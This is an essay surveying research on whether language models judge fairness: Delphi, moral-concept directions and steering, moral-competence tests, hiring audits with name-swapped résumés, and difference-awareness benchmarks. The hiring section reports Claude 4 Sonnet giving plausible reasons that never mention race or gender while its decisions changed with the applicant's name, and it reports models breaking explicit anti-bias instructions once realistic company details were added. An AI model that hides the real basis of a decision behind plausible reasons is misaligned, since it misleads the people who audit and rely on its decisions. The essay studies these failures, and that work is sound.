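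A good result on a metric is weaker evidence. Department A admitted 60% of both its male and female applicants, and an auditor who checked only those rates would not have learned about the 60 women it rejected.

### Do language models respond to the causal story?

Researchers could test a language model by giving it the admissions table with each history in turn and checking whether its verdict on fairness changes, as it should. No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have run this test, but two studies examine abilities it would require.

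In *Beyond Demographic Discrimination*, Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2026) wrote 697 scenarios about pairs of people with identical qualifications but different demographic characteristics, such as race or gender. They gave six models the same facts and asked separately which person was likely to do better and what should happen. Someone who knows about discrimination might predict unequal outcomes but recommend equal treatment. The researchers scored each model by how much more often it treated the two people alike when deciding what should happen than when predicting. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored +0.55 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored +0.52. GPT-5.5 scored −0.14, or +0.02 when the researchers removed an instruction to pick one candidate.

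Some models thus distinguish what is likely from what is right, which judging fairness requires. But the scores depend partly on wording, since removing single words from a simplified prompt shifted some averages by up to 0.46. All six models also favoured whichever candidate came first when they had to choose between identical ones. Because the scenarios don't vary how a disparity arose, the study doesn't show whether the models would take the cause into account.

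Chang (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment*, used 454 short causal stories to test whether models judge causal claims correctly, including in cases of Simpson's paradox. Judging causal claims correctly is only part of what a verdict on fairness requires. GPT-5.2 answered "conditional" to 92% of the counterfactual questions, often when a definite answer was available. "It depends" would be correct for a model that had seen only the admissions table, but a model that still said so after reading that A had turned women away would have failed to use that information.

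A direct test could compare two versions of the story. In one, A hands out its application forms only at a club, and the story mentions elsewhere that the club doesn't admit women. In the other, the club is open to everyone and all other details are the same. To change its verdict between the versions, a model would have to work out how the rule kept women from applying. Just adding the words "turned away" to a prompt wouldn't be enough, because a model could have learned that such words usually accompany unfairness.

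## Learning fairness from human moral judgements

A system that judges fairness needs a norm as well as the causal facts. One way to supply it is to train the system on a very large number of human moral judgements. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI tried this with Delphi, which they released as a paper and a public website in October 2021. Visitors could type in an action and read Delphi's moral judgement of it. People began posting its answers on social media almost immediately, according to *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022).

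### Delphi's 1.7 million judgements

Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) describe the system in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, the journal version of the original paper. They started with a language model of 11 billion weights, already trained on common-sense questions, and trained it further on 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations. The judgements came mainly from educated, white crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online) in the United States. Some concerned fairness. For example, the right answer to the statement that we should not pay women and men equally was "No, we should".

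Delphi agreed with the crowdworkers 92.8% of the time on cases from the same collection that it had not trained on. GPT-4, given no examples, agreed 79.5% of the time. These scores are now dated, and the comparison favoured Delphi because it had learned how this collection labels things. Delphi's score of 86.9% with only a thousandth of its training examples is more informative. So few cases could hardly teach a network morality from scratch, so it had probably learned much of what it needed from ordinary text and used the examples to learn what kind of answer the researchers wanted.

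Delphi's verdicts also changed with context. It labeled killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save a child okay, and killing a bear to please a child wrong. The researchers wrote 259 situations to test this. When they added context to a simple situation, Delphi's verdict always shifted in the same direction as people's, and in 74.5% of cases the size of the shift matched too.

Other changes of wording exposed its weaknesses. Nautilus' *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us. Now What?* reports that Delphi considered "becoming a robot" bad but "becoming a cyborg" acceptable. According to Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas*, the researchers admitted that Delphi struggled with unlawful acts, such as running a red light when in a hurry. They also mention that it made mistakes people rarely would on unusual questions, such as whether genocide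 is acceptable if it creates jobs.

Jiang and colleagues came closest to testing fairness when they combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 descriptions of people, making 8,094 sentences such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi's answers disagreed with 1.3% of all the sentences and 6% of those about people's wealth or class. When the sentences said that people "should have" the right, its answers disagreed with only 0.2%.

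This reversal may be reasonable, since many people lack rights they ought to have, and Delphi may have treated the original sentences as claims about the world as it is. But even with the "should" wording, it still denied some rights to homeless people and people from North Korea. A system that applied a principle of equal rights would not make these exceptions.

### Describing opinions and giving verdicts

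Delphi learned what its labellers would typically say, so critics could object that it presented an average of opinions as ethics. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) argues that even a perfectly representative sample of judgements would be useful only for describing what people think. Jiang's team had presented Delphi as a descriptive system, but the critics replied that a moral judgement is a claim about what people ought to do, so a system that makes such judgements inevitably creates and reinforces norms.

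Jiang and colleagues say that they don't necessarily endorse the judgements in their collection. They defend their approach by citing the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 to present many people with moral cases and look for common patterns in their answers. Rawls later held that ethics must work "from both ends". Principles of justice can be used to correct a widespread prejudice, and firm judgements about cases can be used to revise a principle. Philosophers call this method reflective equilibrium. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that Delphi works only from judgements about cases.

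The researchers also built a hybrid version to show how Delphi might be combined with explicit moral rules. Given a sentence about committing mass genocide to achieve a greater good, it separates "mass genocide" from "achieve a greater good" and gets Delphi's judgement of each. It adds verdicts from ten general rules, such as "do not kill", and selects the overall judgement with the fewest contradictions. This makes the reasoning easier to inspect, but the researchers had to choose the rules, which reintroduces the value judgements they had hoped to minimise by learning from examples.

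Their reply answers part of the criticism, because a collection of considered judgements is a reasonable place to start a theory of justice. But Rawls wanted to discover the principles behind people's judgements, and Delphi doesn't output any. Any patterns it learned are hidden in its weights, and its answers alone don't show whether those patterns include a principle of fairness or only the usual opinions about familiar cases.

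### How to find a fairness direction

In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) looked for moral concepts in the activations of 14 newer language models with 7 to 70 billion weights. The models form seven pairs of a base model, trained only to predict text, and a version trained further to follow instructions. The researchers wanted to know whether these models organise moral concepts internally or reproduce the moral language of the training data with no stable set of concepts behind it ("moral mimicry").

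The researchers took their categories from moral foundations theory, which divides people's moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each foundation, they assembled about 200 one-sentence scenes. A language model wrote most of the scenes in the style of an established psychological test, and experts checked them. A fairness scene in this style might be "You see a runner taking a shortcut during a race."

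As a control, the researchers collected another 216 scenes in which somebody breaks a convention without doing anything immoral, such as wearing pyjamas to a restaurant. If they had compared cheating with harmless behaviour, the difference might have reflected anything that people disapprove of. This control depends on morality and convention being different. But Jiang and colleagues had put both into Delphi's training data because they accept recent arguments in psychology that there is no coherent line between the two.

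The fairness direction v is a concept direction of the usual kind. At each layer, Yu and colleagues subtracted the average activations for breaches of convention from the average for fairness violations, and scaled the result to length 1. To score a new text, they measured how far its activations h extend along the direction:

s = v · h

For example, if a layer had only two units and the averages were (3, 1) and (1, 1), the direction would be (1, 0). A new text with activations (2.5, 4) would score 2.5.

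### The check on Reddit posts

The scenes are short and all begin the same way, so a direction that separates them might fail on ordinary writing. Yu and colleagues therefore tested the direction on Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral foundation. They gave the models only the text of each post and used the labels afterwards to group the scores. If the direction tracks fairness, posts about fairness should score higher than posts without moral content.

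In every base model, posts about each of the five foundations scored modestly higher than comparison posts at the best layer. In the typical base model, a randomly chosen post about authority, the clearest foundation, had a 61% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen comparison post. For loyalty, the least clear, the chance was 56%, and fairness was in between. A useless direction would give 50%. The researchers used these same posts to choose the layer with the greatest separation, so the results look somewhat better than they would on fresh posts.

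Still, a direction computed from sentences of about 13 words can detect a moral foundation in messy online arguments with some success, even in models trained only to predict text. Further training changed directions that were already there. It made care much easier to detect in the smaller Llama model and all five foundations harder to detect in the smallest Qwen model.

The results for fairness were less consistent than the average suggests. In the instruction-trained version of the smaller Llama model, the scores of posts about fairness partly overlapped with those of the comparison posts. In three of the four Llama models, posts about fairness scored lower than the comparison posts at some layers, the opposite of what the direction should produce.

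Fairness was also closer to authority than to care in 12 of the 14 models, although moral foundations theory groups it with care. Yu and colleagues attribute this to training that rewards compliant behaviour. The scenes may also have contributed, because cheating usually involves breaking a rule. A fairness direction that lies close to obedience would be a poor guide when a rule is unfair, as when department A refused applications from women.

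### Does the direction follow fairness or its vocabulary?

A fairness direction could measure something that merely accompanies fairness, a problem it would share with the truth probes that failed on negated statements. Yu and colleagues ruled out some possibilities. Their scenes about fairness and convention are similar in length and use about equally positive words, so the direction is unlikely to measure length or negative tone. But it could still measure subjects that may be typical of fairness violations, such as exams, wages and queues. These subjects would also be common in Reddit posts about fairness.

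One could separate the concept from the vocabulary by using pairs of scenes with nearly the same words. In one scene, a woman in a queue swaps places with a friend behind her, and nobody else has to wait longer. In the second, she lets a friend who has just arrived stand in front of her, and everyone behind her loses a place. A direction that follows fairness should give the second scene a higher score, while a direction that follows talk of queues should score them about the same. Yu and colleagues did not run such a test.

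They did break the directions down into finer parts with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few features from a long list:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b

Each dᵢ is the direction of a feature, fᵢ is how strongly the feature is active, and b is a constant. In two of the four models examined, the list had about 131,000 features, of which 64 were active for any given token. At every fourth layer, the researchers picked the ten features whose directions were closest to each moral foundation. They then searched 50,000 web documents for the passages that activated these features most. GPT-5.1 described each feature, and human experts corrected about 8% of the descriptions.

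The search found recognisable features for care, including one for extreme suffering and another for empathy, but very little for fairness. Only four of the nearly 70 features that the researchers list are labelled "fairness", and none of these clearly concerns cheating, favouritism or equal shares. Their descriptions mention the quality of scientific evidence, laws and institutional decisions, the duties of companies, and positive and negative attitudes to life. The search covered only certain layers and a small sample of documents, so better features may exist. But these four don't support the idea that fairness is clearly represented in the models' activations.

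### Steering a questionnaire

Yu and colleagues used steering to test whether the directions affect a model's answers. They gave the models a questionnaire that psychologists use to measure moral foundations, in which people rate statements from 1 to 5. They steered each model at one layer, either along the direction or against it, with pushes of up to 20% of the layer's usual activation size. They then averaged the five possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gave to each, rather than taking a single answer.

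Steering along the fairness direction changed the fairness score almost linearly in all 14 models, but the size of the effect varied greatly. In the smaller Llama model, the reported slopes imply that a 20% push changes ratings by almost 0.3 points after instruction training but less than 0.1 before it. In the Qwen models, by contrast, instruction training made the answers harder to steer. Steering hardly affected general ability, lowering scores on a test of academic knowledge by at most 2.25 percentage points in the 11 models the researchers tested for this.

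Steering with the ten finer features usually had an even larger effect, including for foundations whose features had vague descriptions. This is only partly independent evidence, because the researchers chose the features for pointing in roughly the same direction as v, so adding them together recovers some of v.

These results show that the direction can influence ratings, but not how it does so. The researchers compared each direction with the score for its own foundation, and the fairness score would also rise if the fairness direction made a model agree more strongly with any moral statement. They partly addressed this by testing a direction running from authority to care, which should raise some values on a separate questionnaire and lower others. The changes had the predicted sign in 76% of cases, but only 4 of 14 models moved as predicted on a question about the model's political views,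 and neither test involved fairness.

Agreeing with a statement about fairness is also different from judging a case fairly. Yu and colleagues cite a study by Nunes and colleagues that found "moral hypocrisy" in language models, meaning that their judgements of particular cases did not match the principles they endorsed. Researchers could test whether a model ordinarily uses the direction by removing it while the model decides who should get extra time in an exam. If its decisions became worse while its judgements about cruelty stayed the same, that would be much stronger evidence that the model uses a concept of fairness.

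### Equality and proportionality under one name

The term "fairness" covers ideas that can conflict, such as equality (equal shares) and proportionality (shares that match people's contributions). Psychologists who work on moral foundations theory now treat these as separate foundations, and the questionnaire measures both, but Yu and colleagues averaged them into one score.

This average could hide opposite effects. If steering raised the ratings for equality by 0.6 points and lowered those for proportionality by 0.2, the average would still rise by 0.2, and the model would appear to give more weight to fairness in general. Scenes of cheating also fail to separate the two ideas, because people who favour equal shares and people who favour rewarding effort both condemn cheating. A more informative test would be to compute a direction for each idea and check whether steering along one of them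 changes how a model divides a bonus between a fast worker and a slow one.

Yu and colleagues conclude that language models are more than "stochastic parrots mimicking moral language". They have good evidence that the models separate moral content into several kinds, and that this begins when the models learn to predict text. Their evidence about fairness in particular is weaker, and the organised directions they found do not rule out mimicry. Simmons, whom they cite, found that models adapt their moral justifications to the political identity in the prompt. A model needs to distinguish care from loyalty to produce convincing arguments for both liberals and conservatives, so a mimic could have these directions just as well as a system with stable principles could.

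### Acceptable answers and the reasons for them

A mimic might give acceptable answers most of the time, so researchers need another way to tell the two apart. Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and their co-authors, from Google DeepMind and several universities, distinguish moral performance from moral competence in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (*Nature*, 2026). A system performs well if it gives morally appropriate answers, and it is competent if it gives them because of the morally relevant considerations.

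The difference matters when a system is given cases nobody has tested. UAB, one author's university, gives the example of deciding who should receive an organ transplant. A model that has picked the right patient in a hundred familiar cases might have relied on something that happened to correlate with medical need, much as the skin-cancer classifier relied on rulers.

Haas and colleagues describe three obstacles to testing for competence. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) explains the one they call the facsimile problem, the difficulty of knowing whether a model is reasoning about a moral question or reproducing patterns from its training data. Another is that moral decisions depend on many considerations at once, some of them not moral. The third is pluralism, since people in different places accept different answers and developers sell the same model to all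 of them. The team recommends combining adversarial tests, which try to make an apparent competence break down, with tests designed to confirm it.

Existing tests of moral competence mainly check whether models match human judgements in carefully prepared scenarios, according to Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar's survey of 69 papers from 2020 to 2025. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* adds that the available tests define competence in different ways and therefore lead to different conclusions about the same abilities.

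Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, scored whether a model notices the morally relevant features of a situation, weighs them appropriately, connects them to reasons, reaches a coherent judgement and recognises when it needs more information. They compared six leading models with ordinary people and professional philosophers. On standard scenarios, the models generally did better than the ordinary people. On new scenarios that hid the relevant features among irrelevant details, the result reversed.

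Standard scenarios often make the morally relevant facts easy to spot. If someone asks whether a judge may award a baking prize to her own landlord, the conflict of interest is obvious from the question. The conflict is harder to notice in a long account of a village fair that mentions, between the weather and the cakes, that the judge rents her house from one of the bakers. A competent model should change its verdict if the landlord is not competing, and keep it if only the cakes are different. The models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better, but the reversal shows that high scores on the standard scenarios were a poor measure of competence.

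*Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025) argues that tests must also examine the reasoning a model writes out, because a correct verdict doesn't show that the model reasoned its way to it. But written reasoning can be mimicry too, since a model might cite the conflict of interest because such explanations usually follow such verdicts. Varying the facts of the story is a better check, and researchers could combine it with activation editing to see whether the feature the model cites determines its answer.

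None of these tests requires a model to care about fairness. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* notes that if competence also requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others, current language models don't have it. The less demanding definition in the *Nature* paper allows a system to be competent without a conscience.

### A view from everywhere

Even a system that responds to all the relevant considerations needs a way to weight them, and people tend to favour principles that benefit people like themselves. Rawls's solution was to imagine choosing the rules of society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing one's own class, race, sex or talents. Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, suggests that language models might approximate this impartiality through a "view from everywhere". Instead of removing identities, as Rawls did, a model accumulates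 descriptions of many identities and occupies none of them. It therefore has no personal interests such as a salary or a child's place at a good school.

Impartiality alone does not settle what is fair. Neuman points out that the economist John Harsanyi used a thought experiment similar to Rawls's but arrived at a different principle. Suppose one policy gives nine people a welfare of 60 and a tenth person 10, while another gives all ten people 50. Someone who had an equal chance of being any of the ten and wanted the highest expected welfare would choose the first policy, because its average is 55. Rawls would choose the second because it is better for the person who is worst off. Both choices are impartial, so a model without personal bias would still need a principle for choosing between them.

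The more practical objection is that the text over-represents some groups of people. Neuman himself stresses that wealthy, educated people with connections to institutions write and preserve more documents than others, that many collections favour English, and that outsiders often write the descriptions of marginalised groups. He cites work by Santurkar and colleagues in which models' answers to opinion questions were closer to some demographic groups' answers than to others'. Delphi showed the same weakness on a small scale when it called eating with the left hand normal in India, where many people consider it unclean.

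Adding more text from neglected societies would help, but somebody would have to decide how much. Neuman asks whether to weight voices by population, by vulnerability or equally, and whether to count hateful views at all. He concludes that no neutral answer exists, and that models should advise people rather than decide for them.

Neuman sees four possible explanations for why a model might sound impartial. It may apply a principle such as Rawls's, average the opinions in its training text, repeat the views of the institutions that produced most of that text, or use the inclusive language its developers rewarded. Comparing base models with their later versions could help distinguish the last explanation from the others. Yu and colleagues made this comparison for moral directions and found that the base models already had them, but did not test whether the models' decisions were impartial.

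The abstract of Neuman's draft mentions data, but the draft reports none, so the view from everywhere remains a hypothesis. He describes experiments that could test it. Researchers could ask a model to choose a policy when it has no assigned identity, when it is told it is rich or poor, and when it is told it could turn out to be anyone. They could also invent groups, such as the Orins and the Belans, so that the model cannot fall back on familiar political arguments. In another version, a historically dominant group is now the poorest, and researchers check whether the model protects the worst-off people or the group it has learned to associate with disadvantage.

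He thinks a fair model should treat a group's name as irrelevant when people's circumstances are the same, but take account of disadvantage and historical barriers when these affect people's opportunities.

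## When group membership should count: hiring and affirmative action

Group membership usually should not count in hiring. If two applicants have the same qualifications, their race and sex should not affect who gets an interview. An employer can include this rule in its instructions to a language model, and several studies have examined whether models then follow it.

### The same résumé under two names

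Economists test employers for discrimination by sending them applications that differ only in the applicant's name. Karvonen and Marks ran the same kind of test on language models in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025). They took 111 real résumés of IT workers, put names typical of black or white men or women on them, and asked models whether to interview each person. Every prompt also contained one of four warnings against bias. One said that race and gender must not influence the decision, and that this ruled out favouring disadvantaged groups as well as discriminating against them.

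In a bare version of the task, the warnings worked, and interview rates for black and white applicants differed by at most 2 percentage points. The gaps returned when the researchers added details that a real employer might supply, such as the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, the gap for the open model Mistral Small grew from 2 points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. The largest gap was about 12 points when averaged over the four warnings, but gaps reached 15 points with some individual warnings. The models consistently favoured black applicants over white ones and women over men.

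The gaps stayed about the same size when the researchers deleted the passages from Meta's careers page that praise diversity, which might have encouraged the models to favour some groups. Asking for a sentence or two of reasoning before the answer removed the gaps in the commercial models, but they returned when the researchers added that only the top 10% of applicants should get an interview.

A company's name and location don't affect whether race should count. Someone who understood the rule and meant to follow it would apply it with or without those details. The models followed the rule in the simple setting where researchers usually test them but broke it in a setting closer to real use, much as the skin-cancer classifier did well only on photographs like those in its training data.

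### Reasons that leave out the name

Karvonen and Marks also checked whether the models' written reasoning revealed the bias. They searched it for keywords and had GPT-4o review it, and found no mention of race or gender. They then looked at 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet, a reasoning model, changed its decision when the name changed. Its reasoning did not mention race or gender either.

In one case, the model accepted Tamika Williams and rejected Todd Baker on the same résumé. Its assessments of both listed about 20 years of experience, an engineering degree, a military background and a résumé that could look more polished. It explained the acceptance by describing Williams's skills as transferable, and the rejection by saying that Baker's military background and dated résumé format might keep him out of the top tier. Either explanation looks reasonable by itself, so an auditor who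 read only Baker's file would have no reason to suspect that his name mattered.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) compares two models that both slightly favoured applicants they took to belong to a minority. Race came up in 67.5% of Grok's responses but only 6.0% of GPT-4.1's. Reading a model's reasoning can therefore expose a bias, but finding none there is weak evidence that the model is unbiased.

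### Removing race and gender from the activations

Since the warnings were unreliable, Karvonen and Marks tried activation editing on four open models. They computed a concept direction for race and another for gender from a separate set of invented scenarios. At every layer, they then moved the activations v to a neutral point along each direction:

v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

Here u is the direction, scaled to length 1, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages. If the average is 3 for white applicants and 1 for black applicants, the edit sets every applicant's value to 2. Setting the value to zero had stopped some models from giving valid answers.

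The edit reduced the gaps to less than 1 point in most cases and less than 2.5 in all of them. It also worked when the résumés had no names and the only clue to race was a college alumni group, such as Howard University's, a historically black institution, so the direction seems to capture race more generally rather than just a list of names. This is good evidence that the models were using their representation of race to make decisions, even though their explanations didn't mention it.

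As a side effect, the edit lowered scores on a test of general knowledge by 0.1 to 3.7 points. In the realistic setting, it raised the acceptance rate of one model, Gemma-3 12B, from 53.5% to 67%. Closing a gap of about 10 points between two groups should change the average by only about 5 points, so the edit apparently also made this model less strict.

More importantly, the edit makes the information unavailable, like covering the name on an application form, so the model does not need to understand why it should ignore the information.

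### Newer models

No published study appears to have repeated the experiment with company details on models released in 2026. The closest is *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026), which audited 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of identical applications, one with a typically black name and one with a typically white name. The oldest, GPT-3.5, accepted only the white applicant in 953 pairs and only the black applicant in 443, a gap of 2.1 percentage points. A 2022 experiment with real employers found a gap of 1.6 points in the same direction. Every newer model either had no significant gap or favoured black applicants, by up to 3 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, had no significant gap for race or gender.

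This is encouraging, but the prompts didn't describe the company's culture, and the models answered with a single word. Models in the 2025 study had also looked fair in a simple setting. The new audit doesn't show how GPT-5.4-mini would perform with a careers page in the prompt.

The preferences also depend on what the model has to do. In a report for the Manhattan Institute, Rozado (2026) describes a study in which models tended to choose the woman from a pair of equally qualified candidates but came closer to parity when they rated each résumé separately. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models were more likely to hire women and rated them as better qualified, yet recommended lower pay for them. VoxDev's *AI in hiring* describes an experiment with about 361,000 invented résumés in which older models favoured women but disadvantaged black men. These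 results don't fit a model that consistently treats candidates equally, or one that consistently tries to help disadvantaged groups.

Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, looked for the source of the preferences. They gave 29 models invented candidates for 177 occupations and explicitly stated each candidate's race, gender and any disability. Models trained to follow instructions chose women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, black candidates 8% more often than white ones, and disabled candidates 6% less often than others.

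The researchers compared ten of these models with their base versions, which had the same but weaker preferences. The later training made the advantages for women and black candidates about five times as large, and the disadvantage for disabled candidates about two and a half times as large. However, the base models hardly responded to qualifications, and the training also multiplied the weight of qualifications by between 3.4 and 4.5. Much of the increase may therefore reflect models starting to respond to candidates' details in general. Race and gender counted somewhat more relative to qualifications after training, and disability counted less.

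### When ignoring a group gives the wrong answer

Disability also shows why ignoring a characteristic isn't always fair. An employer who gives every applicant the same handwritten test treats them alike but excludes anyone who cannot hold a pen. Wang, Shen and Thaler note that American disability law therefore emphasises reasonable accommodation as well as identical treatment.

Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, call the ability to recognise such cases "difference awareness". They reviewed 37 existing fairness tests for language models and found that 32 were based on treating groups identically, so a model could do well on those without recognising a relevant difference. Their own benchmark has eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions each. In half of each set, the correct answer singles out a group, and in the other half it treats both groups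 the same.

Four of the sets are descriptive, meaning that their questions are about facts. For example, American law makes men but not women liable for a military draft, and someone who considers this unjust should still answer that way when asked what the law says. Another question concerns a shop that bans its staff from wearing headwear. The shop may refuse to let an applicant wear a baseball cap, but the law requires it to make reasonable allowance for a hijab.

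The other four sets are normative, meaning the answers depend on values. In one, the question is whether there should be a greater effort to bring black Americans or white Americans into a given occupation, or no extra effort for either. For college teachers, the benchmark's answer is black Americans, whom it classifies as underrepresented. For sewing machine operators, the answer is neither.

Two scores measure performance. Suppose a model gives these answers to the 2,000 questions in one set:

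| | Singles out the right group | Singles out the wrong group | Treats both alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 questions where a difference matters | 600 | 100 | 300 |
| 1,000 questions where none does | – | 200 | 800 |

Difference awareness is the share of questions in the top row that the model gets right:

600 / 1,000 = 0.60

Contextual awareness compares these 600 answers with the times the model singled out a group when it should have treated both alike:

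600 / (600 + 200) = 0.75

A model needs to score well on both measures. One that always named the disadvantaged group would score a perfect 1.00 for difference awareness but only 0.50 for contextual awareness, because it would single out that group just as often when there was no reason to.

The researchers tested ten models in late 2024. GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9B scored at least 0.95 on two established fairness tests, but rarely above 0.75 on the new ones. More capable models had better contextual awareness, but not better difference awareness. Telling models to avoid bias usually lowered difference awareness, even on factual questions. For example, a model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation might, after this instruction, wrongly say that neither sex was.

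### Who decides the correct answer?

A wrong answer about the draft is a mistake about the law. On affirmative action, the benchmark would also mark someone wrong for answering that neither group needs extra help, but that person could know exactly how many college teachers are black and be giving a considered view about what is fair.

There are good reasons to hold that view. Race is a crude measure of disadvantage, so a policy based on it may help a black applicant from a wealthy family ahead of a white applicant from a poor one. Equal treatment is also easier to check than a rule with exceptions, and it gives officials less room to favour the groups they like. Karvonen and Marks also argued, in one of the warnings they gave their models, that favouring people by race in either direction replaces one bias with another and undermines trust in the process. Gao and colleagues count a preference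 for black applicants as a failure of equal treatment, just like a preference for white ones. American law has moved in this direction too, most visibly with the Supreme Court's 2023 decision against race-conscious admissions at Harvard.

The benchmark's question also leaves out the cause of the shortage of black teachers. As with the university's two departments, the same shortage could have arisen because black people preferred other jobs or because schools refused to hire them, so someone who thinks the cause matters cannot answer the question from the numbers alone.

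The case for taking race into account is strongest if people have been excluded because of it. Ignoring race from now on would leave the effects of that exclusion in place, just as a promise of equal treatment from department A would not help the 60 women it had already rejected. Wang, Phan and colleagues suggest being guided by Rawls's difference principle, which permits social and economic inequalities only if they benefit the least advantaged. Some affirmative action policies are also compatible with equal treatment at the interview. For example, an employer could advertise more widely among black graduates and then choose among the applicants without regard to race.

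Wang, Phan and colleagues acknowledge that people can contest their normative answers, and they advise users to choose the sets whose values suit their purpose. A high score on affirmative action therefore shows that a model knows which groups are underrepresented and agrees with a particular policy, but not that it has found the fair answer.

### Asking about the principle before the decision

The low scores could mean that models fail to recognise relevant differences. In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) suggest instead that models often have the ability, but fall back on the easier rule of treating everyone alike because it is hard to work out which differences matter and what follows from them. People make similar substitutions, for example when they judge how well a politician would govern by how confident she sounds.

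To discourage this, the researchers split the task in two. A model first reads two of Rawls's principles of justice, "liberty" (standing for equal treatment) and "difference", and chooses which applies. It then answers the original question. They tested this on the four normative sets with ten models, including recent ones such as GPT-5.6 Luna and Kimi K2.6. For comparison, the models also answered directly, again after being asked to reconsider, after reading only the two principles, and after seeing two solved examples from the same set.

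The two-step method gave the highest difference awareness in 28 of the 40 combinations of model and question set. But this score covers only the questions where a difference matters. The researchers' detailed results also cover the questions where equal treatment is right, and they include an experiment in which the researchers replaced the model's choice of principle with the correct one or the wrong one. These are the averages for the ten models, in per cent:

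| Question set | Difference awareness: direct | Difference awareness: two steps | All questions: direct | All questions: two steps | All questions: correct principle supplied | All questions: wrong principle supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful assumptions | 33 | 52 | 29 | 40 | 41 | 39 |
| Offensive phrases | 24 | 53 | 60 | 72 | 73 | 70 |
| Affirmative action | 57 | 85 | 55 | 55 | 77 | 38 |
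| Cultural appropriation | 43 | 54 | 65 | 64 | 76 | 56 |

On affirmative action, the models improved greatly in difference awareness, but they also wrongly singled out a group in about 75% of the cases that called for equal treatment, up from about 47% when they answered directly. Overall accuracy did not change. Two models, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen3-4B, scored exactly 50% for contextual awareness, the same score as the imaginary model that always names the disadvantaged group.

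The reason is visible in the first step, where eight of the ten models chose "difference" for more than 96% of the questions about affirmative action, although it was correct for only half. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the two-step method had moved the shortcut from the decision to the choice of principle. But the new shortcut was the opposite of the one they had set out to remove, because the models now treated almost every case as an exception to equal treatment.

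The labels may be part of the problem. Rawls's liberty principle concerns basic liberties, such as freedom of speech, while his difference principle concerns social and economic inequalities. Every question in this set is about jobs, so a model that took Rawls literally could reasonably choose "difference" every time. Asking in plain words whether race should count in each case would avoid this.

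Supplying the correct principle raised the models' accuracy on affirmative action from 55% to 77%. This shows that the models can often apply a principle once they are given the right one, though its label also reveals much of the answer. "Liberty" implies equal treatment, and "difference" leaves only two groups to choose from.

The two-step method improved overall accuracy on harmful assumptions and offensive phrases, but the models did almost as well when given the wrong principle as when given the correct one. On offensive phrases, Qwen3-8B did slightly better with the wrong principle. The improvement therefore cannot have come from the models first identifying the right principle and then applying it.

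### What the neurons show

Zhang and colleagues also searched seven of the models for neurons (individual units) tied to each principle. They gave a model the same question twice, once with each label, and recorded which neurons changed most. They then silenced the 100 most affected neurons in each layer while the model answered questions about affirmative action with the correct label supplied.

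Silencing the neurons tied to difference awareness lowered the score on questions where a difference mattered by 17.11% on average in relative terms (14.2 percentage points). Silencing those tied to equal treatment lowered the score on the remaining questions by 34.89% (20.4 points). Silencing the same number of randomly chosen neurons lowered the scores by only 1.4 and 0.4 points, so the selected neurons clearly influence the answers.

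It is less clear that the neurons represent principles of fairness. The researchers found them by changing a single label in the prompt, so some of them may only encode whether the label was "liberty" or "difference". Silencing them would then lower the model's score by removing information about the label. The researchers also selected the neurons separately for each question. A more convincing test would be to find the neurons on some questions and silence them on others, with no label in the prompt.

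The researchers have two further pieces of evidence for their explanation. The neurons tied to equal treatment were fewer and more often active together, which the researchers interpret as a sign of a simpler rule. In six of the seven models, these neurons were also more active than those tied to difference awareness in over 70% of cases when the model answered directly. In Llama 3.1 8B, this happened in 1,963 of 2,000 cases.

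But the models did not consistently choose equal treatment. When Llama 3.1 8B answered the affirmative-action questions directly, it singled out a group in about 60% of the cases where the benchmark called for treating both alike. On the questions about harmful assumptions, five of the ten models singled out a group in nearly every such case. A preference for equal treatment better explains the other two sets of questions, where models that answered directly usually treated both groups alike. Equal treatment may be one of several shortcuts, and which one a model takes seems to depend on the kind of question.

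### From a principle to a decision

A model can fail to act on a principle even when it has been told which one applies. The hiring prompts stated the rule and said that it applied, but several models broke it when the prompt included a few paragraphs about the company. In the affirmative-action questions, models had more trouble recognising which principle applied than acting on it. Most chose the same principle almost every time, but acted more accurately when the researchers chose the principle for them. On questions about harmful assumptions, the principle a model had just named made little difference to its answer.

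A model's stated principles are therefore weak evidence of how it will decide. Claude 4 Sonnet gave plausible reasons for rejecting Todd Baker, and a model that answers "liberty" before treating two groups alike might have treated them alike anyway. Experiments that change one fact, such as a name, and compare the decisions are more informative.

Activation editing can make a model follow one principle more reliably, but it does not help the model identify where that principle applies. An employer might want a model to ignore race when selecting people for interview, but still to account for the fact that a ban on headwear affects Muslim applicants differently from others. Karvonen and Marks did not test whether their edit interferes with a model's answers about cases like the headwear ban. If it does, the employer could switch it on only for interview decisions, but then a person would decide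 when group membership should count.

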